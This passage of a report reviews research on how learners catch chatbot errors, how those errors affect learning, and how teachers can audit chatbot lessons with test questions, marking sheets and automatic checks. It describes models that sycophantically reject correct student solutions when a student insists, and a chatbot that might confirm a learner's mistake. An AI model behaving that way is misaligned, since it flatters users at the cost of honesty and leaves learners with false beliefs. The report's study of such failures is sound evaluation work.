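The learner's skill is the same in every row. As the chatbot improves, a rejection becomes weaker evidence of an error because there are fewer errors to find.

The last column shows that the learner's judgement still has value. At an error rate of 2%, only about one in 500 of the answers the learner accepts is wrong, compared with one in 50 of all the answers. Whether this benefit outweighs the false alarms depends on what the learner does after rejecting an answer. A learner who looks up a reference answer will make about 206 unnecessary checks to catch 18 errors, which is tedious but harmless. A learner who replaces each rejected answer with their own guess will discard 206 correct answers along with 18 wrong ones, and some of the replacements will be wrong too.

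After dozens of checks that confirmed the chatbot was right, a sensible learner would start to accept answers they were unsure about. The false alarm rate would fall, but the miss rate would probably rise. Rates from a test in which half the answers are wrong are therefore unlikely to hold for a chatbot that is nearly always right.

A learner with the 15% reporting rate from the statistics experiment would report 3 of the 20 errors and miss 17. At least half of that learner's reports would be right only if the learner mistakenly reported no more than 3 of the 980 correct answers. That is a false alarm rate of about 0.3%, far below the rates for the engineering and medical students.

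### Does knowing more help?

Some of the evidence suggests that people who know more about a subject catch more of the errors in it. In the experiment with the AI coding agent in the last section, advanced programmers fixed far more of the silent errors than beginners did. In the econometrics coursework, students with strong academic records were better at finding the hallucination, as were those with good interpretive and writing skills. The ability to apply memorised knowledge helped less.

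Kabir and colleagues found no statistically significant relation between familiarity with a topic and missing an error in it, although six of their twelve participants blamed a lack of expertise for the errors they missed. This is weak evidence that knowledge doesn't matter. Each participant assessed only about five questions on average, so the study could have detected only a strong effect. Participants could also skip unfamiliar topics, which would have removed many of the cases where a lack of knowledge was most likely to show.

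Experts can also do worse than novices when the AI is usually right. Chen (2026), in *When and How Does LLM Support Help Learning?*, asked 95 people, some experienced tutors and others who had never tutored, to judge whether a tutor's praise suited a student's work. With AI advice, the non-tutors were more accurate than the tutors because they followed it more closely, while the tutors often overrode correct advice. The AI alone was right 88% of the time, and people working with it were less accurate on average.

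Following an adviser that is wrong in 12% of cases can earn a learner a high score, but it is a poor way to find the errors. The task also required a judgement about teaching, on which an experienced tutor may hold firm opinions, whereas an experienced examiner who sees 0x4C in the attribute byte of an ordinary file can settle the question by checking the specification.

Chen also tested adding written reasons to the AI's advice. The reasons made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was correct or wrong. This is a problem for learners, who need the explanation even though the answer alone would be easier to doubt.

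*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams of people who answered questions with AI help. A team's skill at answering did not predict its skill at using the AI. Some strong teams ignored good advice and some weak teams followed bad advice, while middling teams best balanced these two risks. Overall, teams failed to adopt correct advice in 3.9% of the cases where it could have helped, and switched to a wrong answer in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right. People gave weight to surface features of the AI's explanation, such as quotations, but coherent reasoning was a better sign that the AI was right.

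### Experience, trust and confidence

The evidence seems to conflict on whether people with more chatbot experience notice more errors. In the statistics experiment, people who had used chatbots more were more likely to report errors. In the engineering survey, students with heavier AI use made fewer correct judgements (a correlation of −0.36).

Deutsch and Oca interpret their result as lower accuracy at detecting hallucinations. But they correlated AI use with the total number of correct judgements, and 16 of the students' 22 mistakes were rejections of correct solutions, so the frequent users may have been too suspicious rather than too trusting. Both studies' findings could be true if experienced users reject more answers, whether right or wrong, though neither study tested this.

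Participants who trusted the statistics chatbot less reported its errors more often, and scepticism about AI also predicted success in the econometrics coursework. However, someone who distrusts every answer will catch many errors but also reject many correct answers. To separate good judgement from general suspicion, a test has to include correct answers and count how many of them people reject. Li, Song and colleagues (2026) have since tested one way to lower trust, making a chatbot's answers sound less certain, in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*.

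Learners' confidence in their verdicts is not much of a guide to whether they are right. The engineering students mostly gave high confidence ratings whether their verdicts were right or wrong, including for several of the six errors they accepted. Students who thought they were better at detecting hallucinations tended to score slightly lower (correlation −0.30), but with only 38 students this could be due to chance.

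Confidence is especially misleading when a chatbot makes the same mistake as the learner. *AI, Take the Wheel* reports that teams failed to take correct advice 64.5% of the time when one AI agreed with their wrong answer.

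## What do errors do to what is learned?

Learners miss many of a chatbot's errors, and the evidence is mixed on whether the errors make them learn less. In the statistics experiment, seeded errors cut practice scores by half or more. But in a later experiment with mathematics learners, people whose feedback contained an error every time learned more than people who got no feedback.

### Feedback that was always wrong and still helped

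In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 252 learners to four groups and had them work through twelve mathematics problems on an online learning platform. The first group got accurate feedback from a language model. The second got feedback with errors in half of the messages, and the third got feedback with errors in every message. The fourth got no feedback. Learners answered the same two questions before and after each lesson, and the researchers measured learning as the rise in the average score.

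The group with accurate feedback and the group whose feedback was always wrong both gained significantly more than the group without feedback. The group whose feedback was half wrong did not. This order is strange because if each error simply took away some learning, the half-wrong group should have landed between the accurate and always-wrong groups.

The learners whose feedback was always wrong also spent more time on the tasks and felt more confused than those without feedback. People who received more errors judged the feedback to be less accurate. Steinbach and colleagues suggest that the always-wrong group noticed the errors, spent longer on the feedback and so thought harder about the mathematics.

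The researchers give contradictory accounts of whether learners found the feedback useful. They first report that the always-wrong group rated it more useful than the other two feedback groups did, but later say that perceived usefulness fell as errors increased. These can't both be true, so the study doesn't show whether learners find wrong feedback useful.

### Does the explanation hold up?

The extra time and confusion are consistent with learners puzzling over bad feedback. But the comparison group had no feedback to read, so some of the extra time may have been spent reading.

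Another result counts against the explanation. Learners who knew more beforehand were better at recognising wrong feedback as inaccurate. If spotting errors produced the learning, these learners should also have gained more from the wrong feedback, and the researchers found no such difference. (They had less room to improve, which may have hidden one.)

Another possibility is that feedback containing an error is still mostly correct. If it sets out the correct method and makes a mistake in the last line, a learner can learn the method and get the final test right.

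Every group saw the same questions before and after, so the repetition doesn't explain the gap between the groups. But the gap may not show an ability to solve new questions, because learners could have worked out the answers to the repeated ones without gaining that ability. The measure is also coarse, since a learner can only score 0, 50 or 100% on two questions per lesson. The half-wrong group's poor result may be partly noise, and a significant gain in one group but not in another doesn't show that the two groups differ.

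The frequency of the errors matters most to anyone applying the result to a real chatbot. A learner who has received four pieces of bad feedback in a row has good reason to distrust the fifth and work the problem out, but gets no such warning from a chatbot that is wrong once in fifty answers. The researchers leave long-term effects to future work, so nobody knows whether the gains lasted.

### Mistakes that teachers plant on purpose

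The idea that errors can teach is older than chatbots. An erroneous worked example is a worked example with at least one wrong step. A typical one in algebra shows a fictional student who starts from 3x − 4 = 5, subtracts 4 and writes 3x = 1. The learner has to explain why this is wrong. (The student should have added 4 to both sides, which gives 3x = 9.)

*The influence of the order and congruency*, an article on how to arrange correct and erroneous examples, describes one widely cited theory of why erroneous examples can help people learn. According to the theory, learners reflect when they reach an impasse and don't know which step to take next. In the best case, they then find the right step and repair the solution. A wrong example is more likely to cause an impasse than a correct one, which a learner can read through without questioning it.

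Research on deliberately wrong examples also supports one part of Steinbach and colleagues' account. *More confusion and frustration, better learning* links such examples to both confusion and better learning, so confusion alone does not show that a lesson has failed.

In the second of two experiments in *Using example problems to improve student learning in algebra* (Booth, Lange and colleagues, 2013), 64 students in ordinary classes that used a computer algebra tutor explained correct examples, incorrect examples or a mixture while they practised solving equations. Those who explained incorrect examples, with or without correct ones, tended to understand the concepts better afterwards. A thesis by McCann (2019) treats the advantage of a mixture over correct examples alone as established. Barbieri and Silla, in *Evoking learning by examples through reducing misconceptions and highlighting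 procedures*, found that explaining incorrect examples worked better than ordinary problem-solving practice.

The benefit of studying errors can take time to appear. Adams, McLaren and colleagues (2014) compared students who studied incorrect examples with students who solved equivalent problems and got feedback. The two groups did about equally well immediately afterwards, but the group that studied incorrect examples did better on a later test. An immediate test, like the one Steinbach and colleagues used, can therefore miss some of an error's benefit or harm.

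### Who benefits from a wrong example?

Große and Renkl (2007), in *Finding and fixing errors in worked examples*, found that the effect of errors on learning depends on what the learner already knows. They gave some people only correct worked solutions to probability problems and gave others a mixture of correct and incorrect ones, with the errors either highlighted or not.

Learners with good prior knowledge benefited more from a mixture of correct and incorrect solutions when they later faced unfamiliar kinds of problem. Learners with little prior knowledge did better with correct solutions only. Highlighting the errors helped the less knowledgeable group but made little difference to the others, who could presumably find the errors themselves.

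Later work places similar conditions on the benefit. According to *Individual Differences in Detecting and Correcting Logical Errors in Mathematical Texts*, only learners with appropriate knowledge benefit. Unlike Große and Renkl, Tsovaltzi and colleagues (2009) included help in their experiments with erroneous examples, because students are not used to learning from mistakes and need support.

These conditions put a novice using a chatbot at a disadvantage. According to *Learning from errors?*, a study of medical students learning statistics, a designed erroneous example contains a common, well-documented misconception, a few prompts or hints, and the correct solution. In the school mathematics materials described in SERP Institute's *About Learning with Examples*, students explain why a solution is incorrect, so they know from the start that it is. The exercise is meant to help them reject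 similar mistakes of their own.

A teacher might ask, "Sam converted 20 degrees Celsius to 66 degrees Fahrenheit by multiplying by 1.8 and adding 30. What did Sam do wrong?" The learner knows to look for a mistake and can see from the solution that Sam should have added 32. If a chatbot gives the same calculation as its own answer, the learner has no cue to look for one, and studying the answer more carefully may well make the learner remember the wrong number better.

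Nagashima and colleagues (2026) connect the two lines of research and conclude that errors are not harmful in themselves, and that their effect depends on how learners engage with them. That seems right, but although thinking hard about an error helps learners who suspect it, it could strengthen belief in the false rule among those who don't.

The most harmful error may be one that gives the learner no reason to suspect it. *Beyond Correctness* (2025), a paper on chatbot feedback in statistics courses, cites a 2023 study by Li and colleagues, which found that telling students a wrong answer is correct had a negative effect on them and was harder for them to detect than other errors. Students can simply move on after such feedback, whereas they have a reason to recheck their work when told that a correct answer is wrong.

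### Wrong answers in a Turkish high school

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, measured the effect of a chatbot's own errors rather than planted ones. They ran a randomised trial with nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey in the autumn of 2023. (The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published it in 2025 as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*.)

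In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students solved practice problems, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. For every exam problem there was a very similar practice problem. The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three conditions during the practice:

- The control group had only the textbook and course notes.
- The second group also had GPT Base, a chat program much like ChatGPT that ran on GPT-4.
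- The third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but had the teachers' solutions and a list of common mistakes, along with instructions to give hints and withhold the answer.

The researchers measured how often GPT Base was wrong by sending it the students' most common message, "What is the answer?", ten times for each of the 57 practice problems. GPT Base gave the right answer 51% of the time. In 42% of its replies the method was wrong, and in 8% the method was right but the arithmetic was wrong.

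These errors clearly hurt the practice scores. From the researchers' estimates, the advantage of a student with GPT Base over a control student on the same problem, in points out of 100, was roughly:

advantage = 36 − 45 × (share of replies with a wrong method) − 49 × (share with wrong arithmetic)

On a problem that GPT-4 always got right, students with the chatbot scored about 36 points higher than students with a textbook. At its average error rates, they scored about 13 points higher. On a problem where it always used a wrong method, they scored about 9 points lower. The two groups would score the same if about 80% of replies used a wrong method (36 / 45), so a very unreliable chatbot could still raise the marks for practice work.

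Bastani and colleagues found no evidence that GPT-4's errors in method lowered students' scores on the matching exam problems. Those scores should have been lower if students had learned false methods from it. In practice sessions, errors in method and errors in arithmetic lowered scores by similar amounts, which suggests that students were copying the answers. Bastani and colleagues point out that students know arithmetic fairly well and should have caught more of the arithmetic errors if they had been reading the solutions.

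A student who copies a wrong answer without reading the working loses marks but doesn't learn the wrong method. This may explain why GPT-4's errors lowered practice scores so much but had so little visible effect on exam scores. The errors may still have harmed students who did read them.

The estimate is also imprecise. Compared with a chatbot that never used a wrong method, one that always did was estimated to lower scores on the matching exam problem by 3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of about 11 to a gain of about 5. The data can't rule out a loss of 11 points, which would have been serious because the control group averaged only 32 on the exam.

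### The separate problem of over-reliance

Students with GPT Base did worse on the exam than the control group, whatever GPT-4's errors contributed:

| Group | Practice score out of 100 | Exam score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

The scores for the two chatbot groups are the control average plus the estimated effect. Relative to the control group, GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. GPT Tutor's exam scores did not differ significantly from the control group's.

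Unlike GPT Base, GPT Tutor had the correct solutions and withheld them from students. Comparing the two programs therefore can't show whether the exam loss came from errors or from students letting the chatbot do the work. The analysis of matching problems points to the second cause, and so do the chat logs. Students with GPT Base mostly asked for the answer, while students with GPT Tutor increasingly asked for help or tried the problem themselves.

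Neither group of students accurately judged how the chatbot had affected their learning. Those with GPT Base didn't think they had learned less or done worse on the exam. Those with GPT Tutor wrongly thought they had done significantly better than they would have without it.

The distinction matters more now than in 2023. Current models solve far more high-school problems correctly, which removes most of the damage to practice scores. It doesn't remove the temptation to copy, which is, if anything, stronger when answers are reliable than when they are right half the time. It is unclear how much a student would lose by copying from a chatbot that never made mistakes. For problems that GPT-4 always solved, the estimated loss on the matching exam problem was 3.5 points, but it was also too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

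In *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (Dolan, 2026), Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, says students used standard chatbots as "an answer machine". According to the article, the trial covered one subject in one school while chatbots were still a novelty, and measured only short-term results.

### Answers on display in a computer science test

Master's students are older and more specialised, and they have more knowledge to draw on when questioning a chatbot. In *Are LLM-based Chatbots Good Enough to Support Computer Science Students*, Stamatakis, Gavali and colleagues (2026) gave multiple-choice tests to 70 master's students at a German university, 36 in a course on visual data analysis and 34 in one on computer vision. Each student took the same test twice, with a suggested break of an hour in between.

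One group in each course worked without AI both times. The second group saw GPT-4o's answers and explanations only during the first attempt, and the third group saw them only during the second. The researchers deliberately included questions that GPT-4o got wrong. GPT-4o scored 90% on the data analysis test and 84% on the computer vision test.

| Course and group | First attempt | Second attempt |
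|---|---|---|
| Data analysis, no AI | 79% | 81% |
| Data analysis, AI first time only | 85% | 84% |
| Data analysis, AI second time only | 81% | 85% |
| Computer vision, no AI | 91% | 92% |
| Computer vision, AI first time only | 86% | 90% |
| Computer vision, AI second time only | 95% | 94% |

In data analysis, where the chatbot outperformed the average student, seven of the eleven students who saw its answers on the second attempt improved. In computer vision, where the average student outperformed the chatbot, none of the nine who saw its answers improved, and two got worse. Stamatakis and colleagues think the chatbot's answers may help students with less prior knowledge and unsettle those with more.

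This is plausible, but the groups had only 9 to 16 students each, and none of the effects was significant on the statistical test the researchers trusted most for small samples. The closest was the difference in improvement between the data analysis groups (p = 0.058). Most of these scores also measure what students did with the answers in front of them rather than what they learned.

The second attempt by students who saw GPT-4o's answers only on their first attempt is more informative about learning. In data analysis, their answers matched GPT-4o's 88% of the time while its output was displayed. An hour later, without the output, they still matched 80% of the time, compared with 65% for students who had never seen it. Some of this agreement probably came from students repeating their own earlier choices, but it suggests that a chatbot's answers, possibly including wrong ones, can still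 influence students after the conversation ends.

### How long does a learned error last?

There is little direct evidence about periods longer than an hour. McGinn, Lange and Booth, in *Creating Worked Examples*, cite earlier work showing that algebra misconceptions from middle school tend to persist throughout students' academic careers and become harder to correct the longer students hold them. But these students practise a wrong method many times, whereas a learner may encounter a chatbot's error only once.

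In *The hypercorrection effect persists over a week, but high-confidence errors return* (Butler, Fazio and Marsh, 2011), participants answered general-knowledge questions about science, rated their confidence in each answer, and then saw the correct one. Half of them answered the questions again immediately, and the other half a week later.

People were more likely to correct errors they had been sure of than errors they had been unsure of, perhaps because being wrong surprised them. This was true both immediately and after a week. But after a week they corrected fewer errors overall, and when they failed to correct one they had been sure of, they were especially likely to repeat their original wrong answer.

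A learner who has been adding 30 to convert Celsius to Fahrenheit could therefore accept the correction to 32, get it right that evening and go back to 30 the following week. Respan (2026), a software vendor, concludes that a correction fades unless the learner practises recalling the right answer at intervals. It also suggests that a chatbot's confident error may be remembered better than a tentative one. The experiment by Butler and colleagues doesn't establish this, because it measured participants' confidence in their own answers, but a confident tone could well make the learner confident too.

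According to Respan, as of May 2026 nobody had published a comparison of how often AI tutors and human teachers leave students with false beliefs. The trials in Turkey and Germany ended the day they began, and Steinbach and colleagues did not follow their learners over the long term. All the evidence on correction applies only when somebody corrects the error, and a learner who picks up a silent error from a chatbot may never hear that it was wrong.

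## How can chatbot lessons be checked for errors?

Someone who knows more than the learners has to check a chatbot for silent errors before the learners rely on it. A teacher or a small team can audit the chatbot by asking it the questions learners would ask, checking every claim in its replies, and recording each error and how much it matters.

Learners may not see the need to check chatbot lessons. *TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026) reports that at the end of a spring 2026 course in statics (the mechanics of structures at rest) at Boston University, 84% of students agreed that they could judge whether an AI-generated solution was correct.

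### Questions that novices would ask

The team starts with the skills in a real syllabus, as *TeachBench* (2026) does to test teaching ability. For a week on FAT32, these might include reading a directory entry, finding a file's first cluster and recovering a deleted file. A fixed list stops the team from testing only the topics that come to mind, and the results show which parts of the course need a human teacher.

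For each skill, the team writes several questions in the words a novice would use. Old course forum posts are a good source, if the students agree. Teachers are a poor substitute for learners. In the classroom conversations that Liu and colleagues collected, teachers trying out their own chatbots stayed for a median of 1.3 minutes, while the intended users stayed for 3.2 minutes and typed a median of nine words per message. Simulated students are an alternative, but Liu and colleagues cite research that found that they differ substantially from real ones.

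These questions all test whether a chatbot can teach someone to read the attribute byte:

| Kind of question | Example |
|---|---|
| Clear | What does the attribute byte in a FAT32 directory entry mean? |
| Vague | whats the 20 after the file name |
| Mistaken | The 20 after TXT is just a space, right? |
| Follow-up | Are you sure? My friend got 4C for a normal file. |

A real beginner could easily ask the mistaken question, because 20 stands for a space elsewhere in the same entry. A sycophantic chatbot might confirm the mistake.

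Follow-up questions can reveal a weakness that problem-solving scores don't show. Apostolakis and colleagues gave thirteen models 200 problems about trusses, which are frameworks of straight bars like those in bridges and roofs. They then showed each model a correct student solution, with a message from the student insisting that it was wrong and that friends, professors and the answer key all disagreed with it. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 95.5% of the problems but confirmed only 78.0% of the correct solutions. Models also rejected correct student solutions to problems they had solved themselves, at rates ranging from 1.6% (Gemini 4 Argon) to 50.0% (GLM-5.3-Flash).

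The researchers never asked about the same correct work in neutral words, so they can't say how many of the rejections were due to sycophancy and how many to a general tendency to find fault. Auditors can separate the two by using both wordings.

Some of the test questions should be newly written. When the student insisted on a mistake, GPT-5.6 Sol did 19 percentage points worse on problems the researchers had written than on textbook problems. This may be because the textbook problems were in its training data, though the researchers did not test this.

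### Testing the product that learners use

Like Apostolakis and colleagues, researchers usually reach a model through an API (an interface for programs). Learners use an app, which may search the web, run code, remember earlier conversations or switch to a smaller model after heavy use. The team should therefore type its questions into the app, on the same plan the learners use, with memory turned off and a new conversation for each run.

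For every run, the team saves the full conversation and records:

- the date, the plan and the model name that the app displays
- the reasoning setting, and whether search and code execution were on
- any custom instructions and uploaded files

Without these records, a comparison can be impossible to interpret. In the truss test, Claude Opus 5 solved 91.5% of the problems at medium reasoning effort, and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 86.0% at high effort. The researchers did not rerun Fable 5.1 at medium effort, so they can't tell whether its lower score is due to the model or the effort setting.

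Testers need to ask each question several times because a chatbot's replies vary. How many times depends on how precisely they need to know the error rate. Apostolakis and colleagues spent about $2,000 running each task once per model. With only one run per task, they could not tell whether differences between models were due to chance.

Companies update their chatbots often, so the team will want to repeat the audit. It can reuse its questions and reference answers if it keeps them off the public web, where they could end up in a model's training text. Apostolakis and colleagues published only five example problems, partly for this reason.

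### Marking one claim at a time

Before anyone reads a reply, the team writes the reference answers and lists the points a good reply must include. Otherwise omissions are easy to miss, as with the Windows traces GPT-4 left out of its first list.

The team then splits each reply into checkable claims. Suppose a learner asks how to tell which entries in a FAT32 folder are ordinary files. The marking sheet for an invented reply might look like this:

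| Claim | Exact detail? | Mark | Severity | Would the error show itself? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each entry is 32 bytes long | Yes | Right | | |
| The attribute byte is at offset 0x0B | Yes | Right | | |
| An ordinary file has the value 0x4C | Yes | Wrong | High | No |
| The attribute byte distinguishes files from folders | No | Right | | |
| The Windows command `chkdisk` looks for faults on the disk | Yes | Wrong | Low | Yes, at once |
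| Entries with the value 0x0F hold parts of long file names | Yes | Missing | Medium | Probably not |

The real command is `chkdsk`. Windows will not recognise the misspelt version, so the learner loses a minute. Nothing alerts the learner to the mistaken 0x4C, and a later script that relies on that value could overlook evidence.

A three-level scale is enough for severity. A low rating means the error wastes a little of the learner's time, a medium rating means it spoils the exercise or leaves a false idea that later lessons build on, and a high rating means it could destroy data or evidence, or hurt somebody. The course teacher should assign these ratings because they depend on what learners will do later. Visibility needs its own column, since a severe error that stops the program immediately may do less damage than a moderate one that nobody notices.

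One wrong claim often causes several more. The team can mark the first as the source and the rest as consequences, so that one arithmetic slip doesn't count as six errors. Apostolakis and colleagues did something similar when they tested whether models could check a student's work. They asked each model to name the first wrong step, because a sign error at the start of a truss solution makes all the later forces wrong.

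Exact details need their own error rate, because averaging them with easier general statements can make them look more reliable than they are. Suppose an audit checks 400 claims, 40 of them exact details, and finds 12 errors, 10 of them in the exact details. The overall error rate is 3%, but the rate is 25% (10 / 40) for exact details and about 0.6% (2 / 360) for the other claims. A teacher who saw only the overall rate might let students rely on the chatbot for exact details such as byte values.

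### Automatic checks for exact details

Software can check many exact details faster and more reliably than people can.

A known-answer test runs the lesson's code or method on an input whose correct result the team already knows. For example, CRC-32, a calculation that ZIP files use to detect damage, should give CBF43926 for the text 123456789, so a chatbot's CRC-32 program that gives anything else is wrong.

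A checksum can expose a changed digit, for example in a credit card number. Starting from the right, the check doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds up all the digits. The total must be a multiple of 10. For 4111 1111 1111 1111 it is 30, but changing the last digit to 2 makes it 31. About one in ten random numbers would pass, so passing is much weaker evidence than failing. The exFAT file system stores a short value calculated from each file name. Microsoft's *exFAT file system specification* treats a mismatch between two of these values as proof that the names differ, but requires software to compare the full names whenever the values match.

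If a lesson includes a complete file or disk structure, the team can open it in an established parser, a program that separates data into its fields, and compare those fields with the chatbot's description. This catches many wrong lengths and offsets.

In a round-trip test, the team writes data in the format, reads it back and checks that nothing has changed. If the chatbot wrote both the writing and reading programs, the test can miss a mistake they share. For example, if both use the wrong byte order, 1,000 will still come back as 1,000 and the lesson will pass. The team should therefore write with the lesson's program and read with an independent one, or the other way round.

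### One rule and what it misses

A specification also contains rules that a short script can apply to every value in a lesson. In FAT32, the top two bits of a new file's attribute byte must be 0. As a formula, this is:

attribute AND 0xC0 = 0

AND compares two bytes bit by bit and gives 1 only where both have a 1. Since 0xC0 has a 1 in the top two places and nowhere else, the result keeps those two bits and clears the others. For GPT-4's byte, the calculation is:

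```
0x4C   0100 1100
0xC0   1100 0000
AND    0100 0000   = 0x40
```

The result is not 0, so the script rejects 0x4C. For 0x20 (0010 0000), the result is 0, so the script accepts it.

The script also needs a known-answer test. In the programming language C, the condition must have brackets, as in `(attribute & 0xC0) == 0`. Without them, C compares 0xC0 with 0 first, and the script rejects every byte, including 0x20. Running the script on one good value and one bad value reveals the fault.

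A parser may accept 0x4C even though it breaks the rule, because software that reads a file is supposed to ignore the top two bits. Forensic parsers also have to tolerate errors, because examiners need to recover what they can from damaged disks. A parser opening the lesson's example without reporting an error is therefore no evidence that every byte in it was valid.

A byte can also obey the rule and still be wrong. The rule allows 64 of the 256 possible values, including 0x10, which marks a folder, and 0x0C, which still has the volume-label flag on. For ordinary files the team can use a stricter rule, attribute AND 0xD8 = 0, which also requires the folder and volume-label flags to be off and leaves 16 values. One of those is 0x21, which marks a read-only file and would be wrong in a lesson about a document that the learner has just saved and can still edit. No rule about the format can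 catch that error, so the team has to compare the byte with the reference answer for that example, 0x20.

Each rule also applies to only one version of a format. In exFAT, the attributes take up two bytes, and the bit that marks a volume label in FAT32 is reserved, so the corresponding rule is attributes AND 0xFFC8 = 0. A team that tested an exFAT lesson with the FAT32 rule would check only two of the eleven reserved bits.

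### Running a lesson's code on a reference disk

If a lesson includes a program, the team can check it by running it on a disk image (a file that holds a complete copy of a disk) whose contents are known. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes such images for testing forensic tools. *AutoDFBench 1.0* (Wickramasekara, Mihiranga and colleagues, 2025) turns this material into an automatic test with 63 test cases and 10,968 scenarios. It covers text searches, deleted files, files whose folder information is lost, the Windows registry (a database of settings) and SQLite databases.

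In one of the text searches, the word "DireWolf" appears in lines numbered 0896, 0898 and 0900. Suppose a program from a chatbot finds the first two lines and nothing else. Its precision, the share of reported lines that are correct, is 1. Its recall, the share of correct lines that it reports, is 2/3. AutoDFBench combines them in an F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 1 × 0.667 ÷ 1.667 = 0.8

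Recall is the part a learner can't see, as with GPT-4's search pattern that missed card numbers with spaces.

AutoDFBench can show that a program works, but it can't check the accompanying explanation. Wickramasekara and colleagues tested the framework without scoring any chatbot. For the text searches, they submitted NIST's expected answers, so the perfect F1 scores show that the scoring works. Some of the scoring is too loose for byte-level lessons. A recovered picture counts as a success if it opens and at least 20% of its bytes match the original. That threshold may suit a damaged photograph, but it would accept a lesson with many wrong bytes.

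### When the reference is wrong

Reference answers contain errors too. Microsoft's FAT32 specification, for example, gives the wrong unit for one byte of a directory entry. FAT32 records a file's creation time in two-second steps, and an extra byte records how far into the step the file was created. The specification describes that byte as a count of tenths of a second with a range of 0 to 199, but 199 tenths is 19.9 seconds, which is longer than the step. The correct unit is hundredths of a second, which gives a maximum of 1.99 seconds.

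Other sources support hundredths. Debian's *msdos_fs.h*, in the Linux source code, labels the byte as centiseconds (hundredths of a second). Microsoft gives steps of 10 milliseconds, up to 1,990 milliseconds, for the equivalent field in exFAT. But the mistake of using tenths has spread to the documentation for a programming library on Mbed, a site for developers of small devices, where a programmer's note adds that the unit "seems to be hundredths". Documentation for The Sleuth Kit, a set of forensic tools, also describes such a field as tenths, with a range of 0 to 199.

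Suppose the recorded time is 10:20:30 and the extra byte holds 150. The byte counts hundredths of a second, so the file appeared at 10:20:31.5. Someone who followed the specification and read the byte as tenths would calculate 10:20:45, which could put two events in the wrong order. In an audit, markers who relied on the specification would reject a chatbot's correct answer of hundredths and accept tenths.

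An experiment can settle the question. The team saves a few dozen files on a FAT32 memory stick at random moments and reads the byte for each. If the unit were tenths, no value could be above 19. With hundredths, about nine in ten will be. (Some programs leave the byte at 0, so the team may have to save the files with a different one.)

AutoDFBench uses registry test files from NIST, which supplies no list of their contents, so Wickramasekara and colleagues extracted the contents with a program library, regipy, and used the result as the reference. They then extracted the contents again with a second library, python-registry. Its output scored about 0.95 against the reference on most tests, but 0.25 on a basic test of data types and 0.0036 on a test with a deliberately manipulated file.

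The low scores show only that the two libraries disagree. Nobody has established which is right, although the researchers take this comparison as support for their reference data. The framework compares text, so the scores could also be low because the libraries printed the same contents differently. Until somebody finds the cause, a correct program from a chatbot could fail those tests.

Apostolakis and colleagues solved each truss problem twice, by two different methods, and accepted the solution only if every force agreed to within 0.0001. A person then compared the result with the textbook or, for new problems, with the intended answer. An audit team can check exact details in a similar way, by looking for two sources that did not copy from each other and running an experiment when they disagree.

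### Two human markers

People still need to judge explanations, omissions and the severity of errors. Two people who know the subject should mark the same replies separately, without knowing which chatbot wrote them, and then look up every claim they disagree on.

How often the two agree shows how clear the marking rules are, but the raw percentage can mislead when most claims are right. Suppose two markers assess 200 claims:

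| | Marker B: right | Marker B: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Marker A: right** | 180 | 6 |
| **Marker A: wrong** | 6 | 8 |

They agree on 188 claims, or 94%. But each called 7% of the claims wrong, and two people who did that at random would agree 87% of the time (0.93 × 0.93 + 0.07 × 0.07). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.94 − 0.87) ÷ (1 − 0.87) = 0.54

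A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so 0.54 is a much more modest result than 94% appears to be.

The same table gives a rough estimate of how many errors both markers missed. If all 20 claims that either marker called wrong are wrong, Marker B caught 8 of the 14 errors that Marker A found, or 57%. If the 14 errors B found were also 57% of all the errors, there were about 24 or 25 in total, and both markers missed four or five. The true number missed is probably higher, because errors that are hard for one expert to spot tend to be hard for another.

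Reviewers can all agree that a lesson is correct and still be wrong. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), twelve people with teaching experience rated twelve teaching videos. The narration in a biology video placed DNA copying in the first stage of meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, but cells copy their DNA before meiosis begins. All twelve raters accepted the explanation as essentially correct, though one remarked that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. Teaching experience evidently does not make up for a lack of subject knowledge, so reviewers should have to cite a reference for every exact detail they mark as right.

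### Measuring the markers with seeded errors

A team can estimate how many errors its markers miss by seeding some of the replies with known errors. If the markers catch 15 of 20 seeded errors and also find 30 real ones, the replies probably contain about 40 real errors (30 / 0.75). This works only if the seeded errors are about as hard to find as the real ones.

Dong and colleagues used this method on their raters. An AI system had also scored each video from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. The researchers changed some of those scores by at least two points and asked the raters how far they agreed with each score. The raters had been warned that the system could be wrong, but did not know that the researchers had changed any scores. They caught 44% of the planted errors and rejected 10% of the AI's correct scores. They caught 29% of the errors that were two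 points off and 55% of those that were four points off.

These planted errors were false scores for videos, so the 44% does not estimate how many false facts an expert would catch in a lesson. The researchers also discarded 8 of their 34 planted errors after checking them. They excluded errors that a rater could recognise only with knowledge from outside the video, and most wrong byte values would be of that kind. Even so, experts can miss more than half of the errors in material they review, so an audit that reports few errors should also report how many planted errors its markers caught.

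### AI as a marker

A language model can mark thousands of claims at little cost, and it may detect errors that people miss. The EduPanel study's AI system, which ran on Gemini 3 Flash, correctly flagged the DNA mistake that all twelve raters had accepted. Dong and colleagues found up to 16 ratings in which the system seemed to have detected something that the raters as a group had missed.

It also scored factual accuracy too high. Its scores averaged 0.83 points above the study's reference scores on the five-point scale, and those from a version that ran on a GPT model were 0.66 points too high. The reference scores came from a single researcher who had read the AI's comments, but reading them would be more likely to hide such a gap than to create it.

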